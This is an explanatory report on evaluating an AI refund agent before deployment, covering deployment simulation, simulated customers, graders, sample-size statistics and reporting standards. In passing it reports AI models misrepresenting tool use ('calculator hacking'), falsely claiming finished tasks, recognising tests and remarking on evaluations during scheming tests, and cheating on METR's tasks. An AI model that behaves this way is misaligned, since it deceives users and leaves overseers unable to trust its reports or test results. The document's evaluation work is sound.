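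OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted the rates of 20 undesirable behaviours, from disallowed sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67. One forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, although OpenAI puts the largest errors at roughly 10 times. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, in 1.7 of 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

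The method did better at predicting the direction of change. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. It did less well against a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. OpenAI reasonably argues that these large changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

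OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues explain that the team registered forecasts before the March release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't have fitted its forecasts to the results, but it made the final ones after the release.

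To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation software. That difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts wouldn't cover the shop's agent, even if it ran on the same model. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating more, but a refund may take six or seven messages, and the customer reacts to each one. To estimate how many conversations end in an improper refund, the shop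 would have to run its test conversations to the end.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make test results a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Suppose the refund agent pays 1% of forbidden requests when it recognises a test and 4% when it doesn't. If it recognises every test case, the tester will report a rate of 1%, but the rate in the shop will be 4%. Running ten times as many cases would make the 1% estimate more precise without correcting the error.

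OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The model labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Replaying real conversations removes most of these signs.

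But these figures measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while it works. To check for that, the team searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment evaluation. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. They appeared in none of the runs on maths and coding tests, even though the model had identified nearly all of those as tests when asked.

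A reader of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, an Alignment Forum post about the study, asked which situations trigger the few remaining remarks, and whether they overlap with the situations that matter most for safety. If they do, the low average is less reassuring than it looks.

The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI found that o3 and its newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training progressed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and similar behaviour. But the trade site Forkast reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, found remarks about being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

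The shop can run a small version of OpenAI's check by mixing 50 real chats with 50 test chats and asking the agent's model to tell which are real. If the model does much better than chance, the shop could rewrite the test customers.

### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the agent uses tools. The new model may try to open a file that the old one never opened, and the test has to stay isolated from live systems. OpenAI therefore had a language model simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model.

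The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge then had to pick the real ending to a session over a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The simulator and judge both ran on GPT-5.4, with prompts the team had tuned over eight rounds, so a different judge might still notice differences.

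The shop probably doesn't need anything this elaborate. A stand-in payment service with fixed rules will at least calculate balances correctly, while a language model might make one up.

### Checks by outsiders

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations. To find out how much this matters, OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data to a factor of 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of cases, OpenAI could correctly predict from WildChat which of two models would misbehave less, which is only somewhat better than chance.

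*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents, including false claims to have finished a task, than for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in its sample had at most two user messages. An outsider who wanted to test a refund agent would learn little from these conversations.

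All the evidence for Deployment Simulation comes from OpenAI, which built the method, the models and the graders and holds the only data that could prove a forecast wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summarises the results but doesn't test them, and no outside group appears to have repeated the study. OpenAI's researchers published the 21-fold error and the failure to beat the simplest forecast, which counts in the company's favour. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that when they used an OpenAI model to compare 15 models from four companies, it may have been "marking its own homework". They got almost the same ranking with another judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

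### Simulated customers at a Brazilian bank

A study from Nubank, a digital bank, is closer to the shop's situation. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents that handle the delivery and replacement of bank cards. Language models simulated customers through whole conversations, and the simulator returned made-up results when the agent made a tool request.

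One check of the simulator compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four past versions of an agent. The same automated grader scored both sets. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.74, though with only four versions that could easily be luck. A simpler simulator, which prompted one language model to act as the customer and another as the tools, ranked the best version last. A shop that tests agents by asking a chatbot to play its customers could therefore choose the wrong agent.

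The simulated customers also wrote too much. In 89.0% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Simulated customers may make the agent's job easier by volunteering details that real customers would leave out. Seven of the bank's experts, who didn't know which conversations were real, correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones.

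Even so, the simulation caught problems before customers ran into them. One candidate model failed to retrieve a card's status properly in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in service. The team improved the candidate's instructions and then tested it with real customers. The share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points. The live trial is good evidence that the new agent worked, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the simulation. Two of the paper's sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, the company that makes the simulator.

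### Choosing cases for one product

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the kit's first version covers four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attacks. None of these quite describes an agent that pays the wrong person. Singapore AISI's July 2026 adaptation of the kit adds mistaken and unauthorised actions.

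Singapore AISI suggests mapping all the categories and variations first, and then selecting cases from each. The refund agent's map could have three dimensions:

- The reason for the request: the item arrived broken, never arrived, doesn't fit, has been worn, or is past the return date.
- The type of customer: polite, angry, writing in poor English, a frequent returner, a fraudster, or someone who never uses the word "refund" and only writes that the coat looks nothing like the picture.
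- The state of the tools: working or failing.

That gives 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 combinations, and three cases of each would make 180. These cases cover every combination, but they are not a representative sample, because a sixth of them involve fraudsters and the share among the shop's real customers is different. The shop still needs a random sample of past chats, or weights to correct for the difference. If the agent is new, the shop can use chats with human staff, though customers may behave differently once they know they are talking to a machine.

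The developer of the agent shouldn't write all the cases alone. In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that already used AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined the applications themselves instead of the underlying models. One reason, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, is that connecting a model to a company's data and processes creates more places where something can fail. One of the pilot's main lessons was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This lesson comes from practitioners' experience rather than an experiment, but it fits the refund agent well, because a clerk who has handled returns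 for ten years knows which excuses customers use.

### Outcomes, steps and graders

The tester should score both the outcome and the steps that led to it. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the right amount reached the right customer. The steps include looking up the order before paying and asking staff to approve anything above $80. An agent that pays a valid refund without looking up the order is right only by luck, and will eventually pay an invalid one.

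Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence of steps only when an agent has a fixed procedure. If an agent can reach the goal by several routes, the tester should check milestones, such as whether the order record is correct at the end, so that the agent doesn't lose marks for taking a sensible shortcut.

Testers then need a way to decide whether each run passes. Fixed rules work well for payments, because a program can compare the amount paid with the amount the policy allows, but they work badly for judging whether a reply misled the customer. People are the most reliable judges of that, but they are slow, so testers often use another language model instead. Singapore AISI warns that these model graders can be inconsistent from run to run and may share the biases of the system they are grading.

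Testers should therefore check a model grader against people, and a single figure for agreement isn't enough. Suppose the agent misleads the customer in 10 of 1,000 conversations. The grader catches 9 of these but wrongly flags about 50 (5%) of the other 990. It agrees with people about 95% of the time, but its flags give a failure rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%. False alarms distort the measured rate more when failures are rare. The shop should have people read every conversation the grader flags, plus a random sample of the ones it passes.

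Alcobaça and colleagues used standing graders that the bank had already compared with human judgements. They state that anyone who adds a grader for a new hypothesis must report that grader's calibration separately.

### Test data that developers can't see

If developers know the test cases, they can tune a system to pass them, and a model may have seen public cases in its training data. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme intended to avoid both problems. Developers submit a model, and NIST runs it on data the developers have never seen. The first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos.

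According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will publish the results, but a result is not an endorsement, and people shouldn't expect similar performance on new data or tasks. The programme tests models, not finished products like the refund agent. Organisations can also contribute their own data and have NIST test leading models on it. A retailers' association could in principle do this with refund disputes, but NIST will accept very few outside tests in the first phase.

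When test data is secret, outsiders can't check whether the cases are any good. The shop can get much of the benefit of secrecy more simply by having the returns clerk write the evaluation set and keep it in a folder that the people who write the agent's instructions can't open.

### Pass marks for the refund agent

The shop should write down its pass marks before the first run, as the EU's AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. Most of these marks have no universal standard. Singapore AISI suggests that testers can list failures they will not accept however well the system does otherwise, and can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or human staff.

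The table applies this to the refund agent. All the cases and numbers are invented.

| Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Complete conversations that match a random sample of past chats | At most 1% end in a refund outside policy |
| Requests that the policy allows | The agent pays the correct amount in at least 95% |
| Requests that the policy forbids | The agent pays no larger a share than staff do on the same cases |
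| Forged receipts, false claims of a manager's approval, repeated attempts | The agent pays no more of them than its previous version did |
| Payment service fails or answers late | The agent never pays twice and never reports a payment that didn't happen |
| Requests for another customer's order, address or money | The agent never reveals or pays anything |
| Refunds above $80 | The agent never pays without approval, including by splitting $120 into two payments of $60 |

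The 1% limit applies to all conversations, not only to those in which someone asks for a forbidden refund. If the shop has 20,000 conversations a month, it accepts up to 200 improper refunds. At an average of $50 each, those refunds would cost $10,000, which the shop can weigh against the cost of more staff.

An agent can meet the limit and still fail. With the earlier figures, the refund agent has an estimated rate of 0.6%, which is under the limit if the shop has run enough conversations to trust the estimate. But the agent fails because, with its safeguards on, it paid only 170 of 200 proper refunds (85%), below the 95% mark.

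A single failure in any of the last three rows stops the launch, and the shop then has to fix the cause and test again. Passing these rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failure that doesn't occur in 50 attempts may still occur in 5,000.

If the shop compares the agent with its staff, it should slip the forbidden requests into their normal work, because staff who know they are being tested will probably read the policy more closely than usual. Comparing the agent with its previous version is easier, since both can run on the same cases on the same day, but small declines can add up. If the shop lets each new version do half a percentage point worse than the one before, the fifth version could be two points worse than the first without ever failing a comparison. A fixed limit such as the 1% prevents this.

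## How many runs does a claim about the system need?

The shop's first pass mark allows at most 1% of conversations to end in a refund outside policy. Running 100 conversations without an improper refund isn't enough to show that the agent passes, because an agent that fails in 2% of conversations would still get through 100 of them without a failure about 13% of the time. The shop needs to run enough conversations that such an agent would be unlikely to pass by luck.

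### A test without failures

Suppose the shop draws each conversation at random from the same population, and the agent fails in a share p of that population. The probability that it gets through n conversations without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

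If a test of n conversations has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 clean conversations and 0.1% after 3,000. Getting it below 1% takes at least 299 conversations without a failure.

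The 95% describes the method, not this particular agent. If an agent's true rate is above 1%, a shop that follows the rule will approve it at most one time in 20. The limit accounts only for chance variation, so it can't correct for an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test.

The same formula applies to the shop's other pass marks. Fifty-nine correct payments in a row would be enough to show that the agent pays at least 95% of proper refunds correctly. The rows marked "never" are much harder to prove. If the agent refuses all 50 requests for another customer's address, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 5.8%.

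### When some runs fail

Suppose the shop runs 500 conversations and 2 end in an improper refund. The observed rate is 0.4%, but an agent with a true rate of about 1.25% would also produce two or fewer failures about 5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore about 1.25%, and the shop hasn't established its claim. With 2 failures, it would have needed 628 conversations. (Many statistics programs print a two-sided interval instead, whose upper end here is 1.44%, so a report should state which kind it uses.)

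The table shows how many conversations the shop needs for each number of failures it will accept. The last column assumes a true failure rate of 0.6%, the shop's earlier estimate for its own agent.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that the 0.6% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 17% |
| 1 | 473 | 22% |
| 2 | 628 | 27% |
| 3 | 773 | 32% |

With the minimum of 299 conversations, the shop would reject an acceptable agent about five times out of six. If it ran 2,000, it could accept up to 12 failures, and the same agent would pass 58% of the time. The smaller test is only practical for an agent that almost never fails.

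The shop can't yet be confident in the 0.6% either. That estimate depends mainly on one failure in 200 ordinary conversations, and the upper limit on the failure rate in those conversations is about 2.35%.

The shop also has to choose the number of conversations beforehand. If it planned to run 299, continue to 473 after one failure, and continue to 628 after two in total, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have three chances to pass. It would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

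### Fifty scenarios, ten times each

Writing 500 different scenarios takes a lot of work, so the shop might write 50 and run each one ten times. The resulting 500 runs are not independent cases. If the agent misreads the policy on worn shoes, it will probably do so in most of the ten repeats, and the shop will have found the same fault several times.

The intraclass correlation measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. At 0, a repeat is worth as much as a new scenario, and at 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run. For m runs of each scenario and a correlation of ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, it is

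1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

Dividing 500 by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 135. If none of the 500 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.2%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent conversations. To get the limit below 1% with ten runs per scenario, the shop would need about 111 scenarios. These figures are rough because the formula works less well when failures are very rare.

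The correlation may be higher than 0.3. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, calculation and other tools, the correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. At 0.7, the shop's 500 runs would be worth only about 68 independent ones. Those agents failed often, so their figures may not carry over to a refund agent that rarely fails. If the shop sees no failures, it can't estimate the correlation from its own data.

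Mustahsan and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of runs. The variance of the average score is

(variance between scenarios) / n + (variance within scenarios) / (nT)

where n is the number of scenarios and T the number of runs of each. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, while the first shrinks as the tester adds scenarios. In their example, where scenarios differ a lot in difficulty, 100 scenarios run four times have a standard error 68% lower than 10 scenarios run 40 times. To estimate its failure rate, the shop should therefore run 500 scenarios once each. This advice suits a fixed configuration like the shop's. For ranking the underlying models, more tasks cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few scaffolds, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found.

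### Average success and reliability

It takes repeated runs to find out whether the agent handles the same request the same way every time. If each run independently has a 95% chance of success, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%.

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time overall has a 66% chance of serving eight randomly chosen customers correctly, whichever requests cause the failures. If all eight make the same randomly chosen request, the chance depends on how the failures are spread across requests. It is 95% if the agent always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest, but only 66% if it fails 5% of the time on every request.

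The shop would rather have the first agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a developer can target failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not failures that change from run to run. The shop could send requests about worn shoes to its staff, but it can't do much about an agent that occasionally mishandles a random request.

Evaluators call the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed "pass^k". In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem in each set-up. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on average but only 15.5% five times out of five. A stronger one solved 63.5% on average and 49.1% five times out of five. If all the problems had been equally hard, the agents would have solved only 0.5% and 10% of them five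 times out of five, so real failures are partly concentrated on particular tasks. The 66% figure is therefore a worst case for repeats of the same request.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared complete runs of the benchmark under identical settings. Depending on the set-up, the highest and lowest of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. If the shop runs its tests once with version 14 of its instructions and once with version 15, a gain of two points could easily be luck.

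Testers can't safely calculate pass^k by raising each scenario's observed success rate to the power k. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every scenario and testers run each scenario five times, it will succeed on all five runs in about 59% of scenarios, and the calculation will treat success on those as certain. The calculated chance of eight successes in a row will average about 65%, although the true figure is 43%.

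*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) recommends counting directly when there are at least k runs per task. When k exceeds the number of runs, its method estimates how success rates are spread across tasks and calculates pass^k from that spread. Extrapolating from 5 runs to 60, the method had an average error of 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points on three collections of maths and science questions, compared with 12.9 to 14.8 for the simple calculation. But with 30 tasks and five runs of each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. If the shop wants to know how often its agent succeeds eight times out of eight, it is better off running each scenario in a random subset eight times.

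### Fifteen models over two years

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the broadest study of agent reliability so far, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed the format of the data.

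They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds or fails in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always pays the wrong person gets a perfect consistency score, so the score only makes sense alongside the success rate.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

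Most agents handled tool timeouts and errors well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. The shop could check for this by writing several versions of each customer message, with typos and abbreviations.

Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but were still not good at predicting which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. A shop that sent refunds to staff for review whenever the agent's confidence was low would therefore catch few of the agent's mistakes. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

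Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and had a language model judge the violations. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs per agent, which would give about as much information as 59 independent runs at a correlation of 0.3. That is enough data to show a broad pattern across 15 models but not to rank two similar ones. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful if a person checks its work, but the shop's agent pays refunds of up to $80 without anyone checking them.

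### These questions, or questions like them

The right interval also depends on which questions the claim is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of questions that resemble them.

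The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the model's varying answers to the same question, and repeated runs reduce it. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the tester could have picked other questions. With 50 scenarios, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the shop's interval for accuracy on requests like these would be about 2.3 times as wide as its interval for those 50 scenarios. The shop needs the wider interval because its pass mark is about future customers.

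Many evaluators report a simple average and don't say which accuracy they mean. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the usual interval around that average is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, but evaluators can often narrow it. The researchers do this with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. In simplified form, such a model might be

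log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

It treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the answers. This makes the estimates more precise, but only if the assumptions fit the data reasonably well, which evaluators can partly check.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to ordinary averages, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of language models could differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider class of questions. A buyer could reasonably say that one model in such a pair did better on this test, but not that it is better at questions of this kind.

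The method also distinguishes a mediocre score caused by failing particular questions from one caused by answering the same question inconsistently. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. A tester would therefore learn relatively more from adding new table questions and from repeating the argument questions.

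The difficulty estimates can expose problems in the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. The shop's returns clerk might likewise write "difficult" cases that the agent handles easily. But no statistical model can correct for missing cases. If the shop's 50 scenarios include no fraudsters, the wider class of similar questions won't include them either.

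### Harms too rare to count

If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million test runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

A tester should therefore expect a million clean runs whether or not the problem exists. To put the upper limit at one in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million clean runs. At 20,000 conversations a month, the shop would take 125 years to collect that many. The shop might reasonably ignore a failure this rare, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would average one a day.

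Carmakers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to deaths on American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

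A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would take even longer. Injuries and crashes are more common, so Kalra and Paddock estimate that a few million failure-free miles could be enough to test for those.

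When counting runs is not practical, the shop can sometimes support a claim by limiting what the agent can do. If the order tool accepts only orders that belong to the logged-in customer, a programmer can check that rule directly, and it will hold no matter what the model writes. The claim then depends on a few lines of ordinary software rather than the model's behaviour in millions of conversations. The programmer still has to look for other ways the claim could fail, such as a memory that mixes up two customers.

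The shop can also test the agent under the rare condition in which the failure would occur. Suppose the agent could pay twice only if the payment service times out, and records show that this happens in one conversation in 10,000. If the tester simulates a timeout in 2,995 varied conversations and the agent never pays twice, the upper limit is 0.1% per timeout. Multiplying that by the timeout rate gives an upper limit of one double payment in 10 million conversations, and the shop needs about 3,000 runs to establish it instead of 30 million. This calculation assumes that timeouts are the only cause of double payments, so it leaves out any that happen for another reason.

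Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is riskier. If the file check and the staff each miss one forged receipt in 1,000, far more than one in a million could get past both, because a forgery good enough to fool the file check may also fool the staff. The shop should measure how often staff approve the forgeries that the check has already missed.

Milder events can give early warning of a rare failure. For example, the tester could count how often the agent tries to open another customer's order and the tool refuses. Frequent attempts would show that the system relies heavily on that refusal. Finding no attempts is weaker evidence, because the rare failure may start in some other way.

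Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about driverless cars to remain even with better methods, and called for rules that change as the technology develops. The shop can at least limit the damage from a risk that no test can measure. For example, capping the agent's total payments at $2,000 a day would limit the money lost to a fault that nobody predicted, although it wouldn't help a customer whose address the agent had given away.

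## What must a report of the test say?

The person who decides whether to launch the refund agent probably hasn't watched any of the test runs. An insurer or payment company assessing the agent's safety has even less information. They all depend on the tester's report. If it gives only a failure rate of 3%, they can't tell whether the agent failed with ordinary customers or with determined fraudsters.

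### The contents of a usable report

| What to include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The same result can support one claim and not another that sounds similar |
| Configuration | Readers can check whether they have the same system |
| Dates | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
| Cases and how the tester chose them | A failure rate on hand-picked attacks doesn't estimate the rate in use |
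| Elicitation effort | A model may fail only because nobody tried hard to make it succeed |
| Grader and its error rate | When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them |
| Number of runs | One failure in 50 runs and 20 in 1,000 are both 2%, but the second is much better evidence |
| Results by category, with intervals | A good average can hide one bad category |
| Failures, with examples | Readers can judge how serious the failures are and whether the grader was right |
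| Excluded runs | A tester can improve a score by dropping inconvenient runs |
| Pass marks set beforehand | A tester who sets them afterwards can choose marks that the system already meets |
| Who ran the test and who paid | Readers can allow for an interest in the result |
| Decision that followed | Readers learn whether the result changed anything |

A test of 200 forbidden requests can support the claim that the agent rarely pays improper refunds, but not that it follows the refund policy, because the policy also entitles some customers to refunds. The International Network advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they have left out. For the refund agent, the omissions might be the phone app and customers who write in Spanish.

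The Network also wants testers to document any change they make to the scoring criteria after seeing early results, along with the reason and the effect. Such changes can be hard to spot from outside. Suppose the agent tells customers that their money is on its way before it has paid them, and the tester decides halfway through that this isn't misleading after all. The failure rate will fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

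A report must also name the exact category each result belongs to. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of maths problems. They trace the score to one subset, "advanced-math", of a version called MATH-500. Someone who reads only "MATH" could assume the score covers the whole collection.

Examples of failures matter because a failure rate doesn't show how serious each failure was. With a cap of $150 per order, six improper refunds might cost the shop $30 or $900 in total. Examples also let readers catch the grader's mistakes, such as marking a refund as a failure when the policy allowed it.

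Testers often have good reasons to exclude a run, such as a crash in the test software. But the agent may have caused the crash, for example by sending a malformed request to a payment service, and excluding the run would then leave a failure out of the results. The report should therefore state how many runs the testers excluded, why they excluded each one, and what the agent had done before the problem occurred.

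### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The report also has to explain how the tester scored unusual runs, such as those in which the model cheated, because the scoring can greatly change the result. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published estimates of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

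To see how the counting works, suppose the shop gives its agent 100 difficult refund requests, and the stand-in order system accidentally includes a field with the correct amount. The agent works out the right answer in 50 runs, copies it from the field in 20, and gets it wrong in 30.

- If the shop counts the copied answers as failures, the agent scores 50%.
- If it leaves those runs out, the agent scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.
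- If it counts them as successes, the agent scores 70%.

Scores that differ by 20 points can produce very different time horizons. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so if success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the scores can change the horizon a lot.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. A copied answer is a failure if the shop wants to know whether the agent does the work it was given. But it is very weak evidence about what the agent could do, since the agent might have found the right amount without help. Counting copied answers as successes would badly mislead a shop whose live order system lacks the field. The shop's best option is to remove the field and repeat the test. If it can't, it should report how many runs were affected, give the score under each rule, and state whether it chose its preferred rule before or after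 seeing the scores.

### What existing standards ask for

NIST AI 800-2 is the US guideline closest to a general reporting standard. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July, and public sources show no final version.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers only automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. One of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to document what they measure and how people will use the results, and to give confidence intervals or standard errors. It also calls for safeguards against cheating and for "qualified claims", meaning claims that state their limits.

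NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, though it expects managers and purchasing specialists to benefit too. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that the draft should give more attention to non-technical readers, because insurers and certification bodies increasingly rely on test results.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal from the similarly named Evaluation Cards, reviews 68 papers and presents a short form that a developer fills in for one model. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, and each benchmark score with its metric and how the tester prompted the model. It also has a section for outside risk assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link. Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base from existing documentation. It has "N.A." under safety tests, outside assessments and several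 of the metrics, which makes the gaps easy to see.

They also want developers to let readers challenge a claim through a form, with a team responsible for replying and published deadlines. This would suit the shop, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refused has evidence that the tester lacks.

For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues' software collects public results, adds descriptions of the benchmarks, and flags what is missing, so nobody has to fill in a new form. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, is narrower and began with tests of whether models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

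| Standard | What it describes | Does it cover the deployed system? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmark tests | Partly; it includes agents, but as they perform on a benchmark |
| STREAM | Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities | No, the model |
| EvalCards | Scores and outside assessments for one model | No, the model |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results, their settings and sources | Mostly the model, with two extra fields for agent tests |

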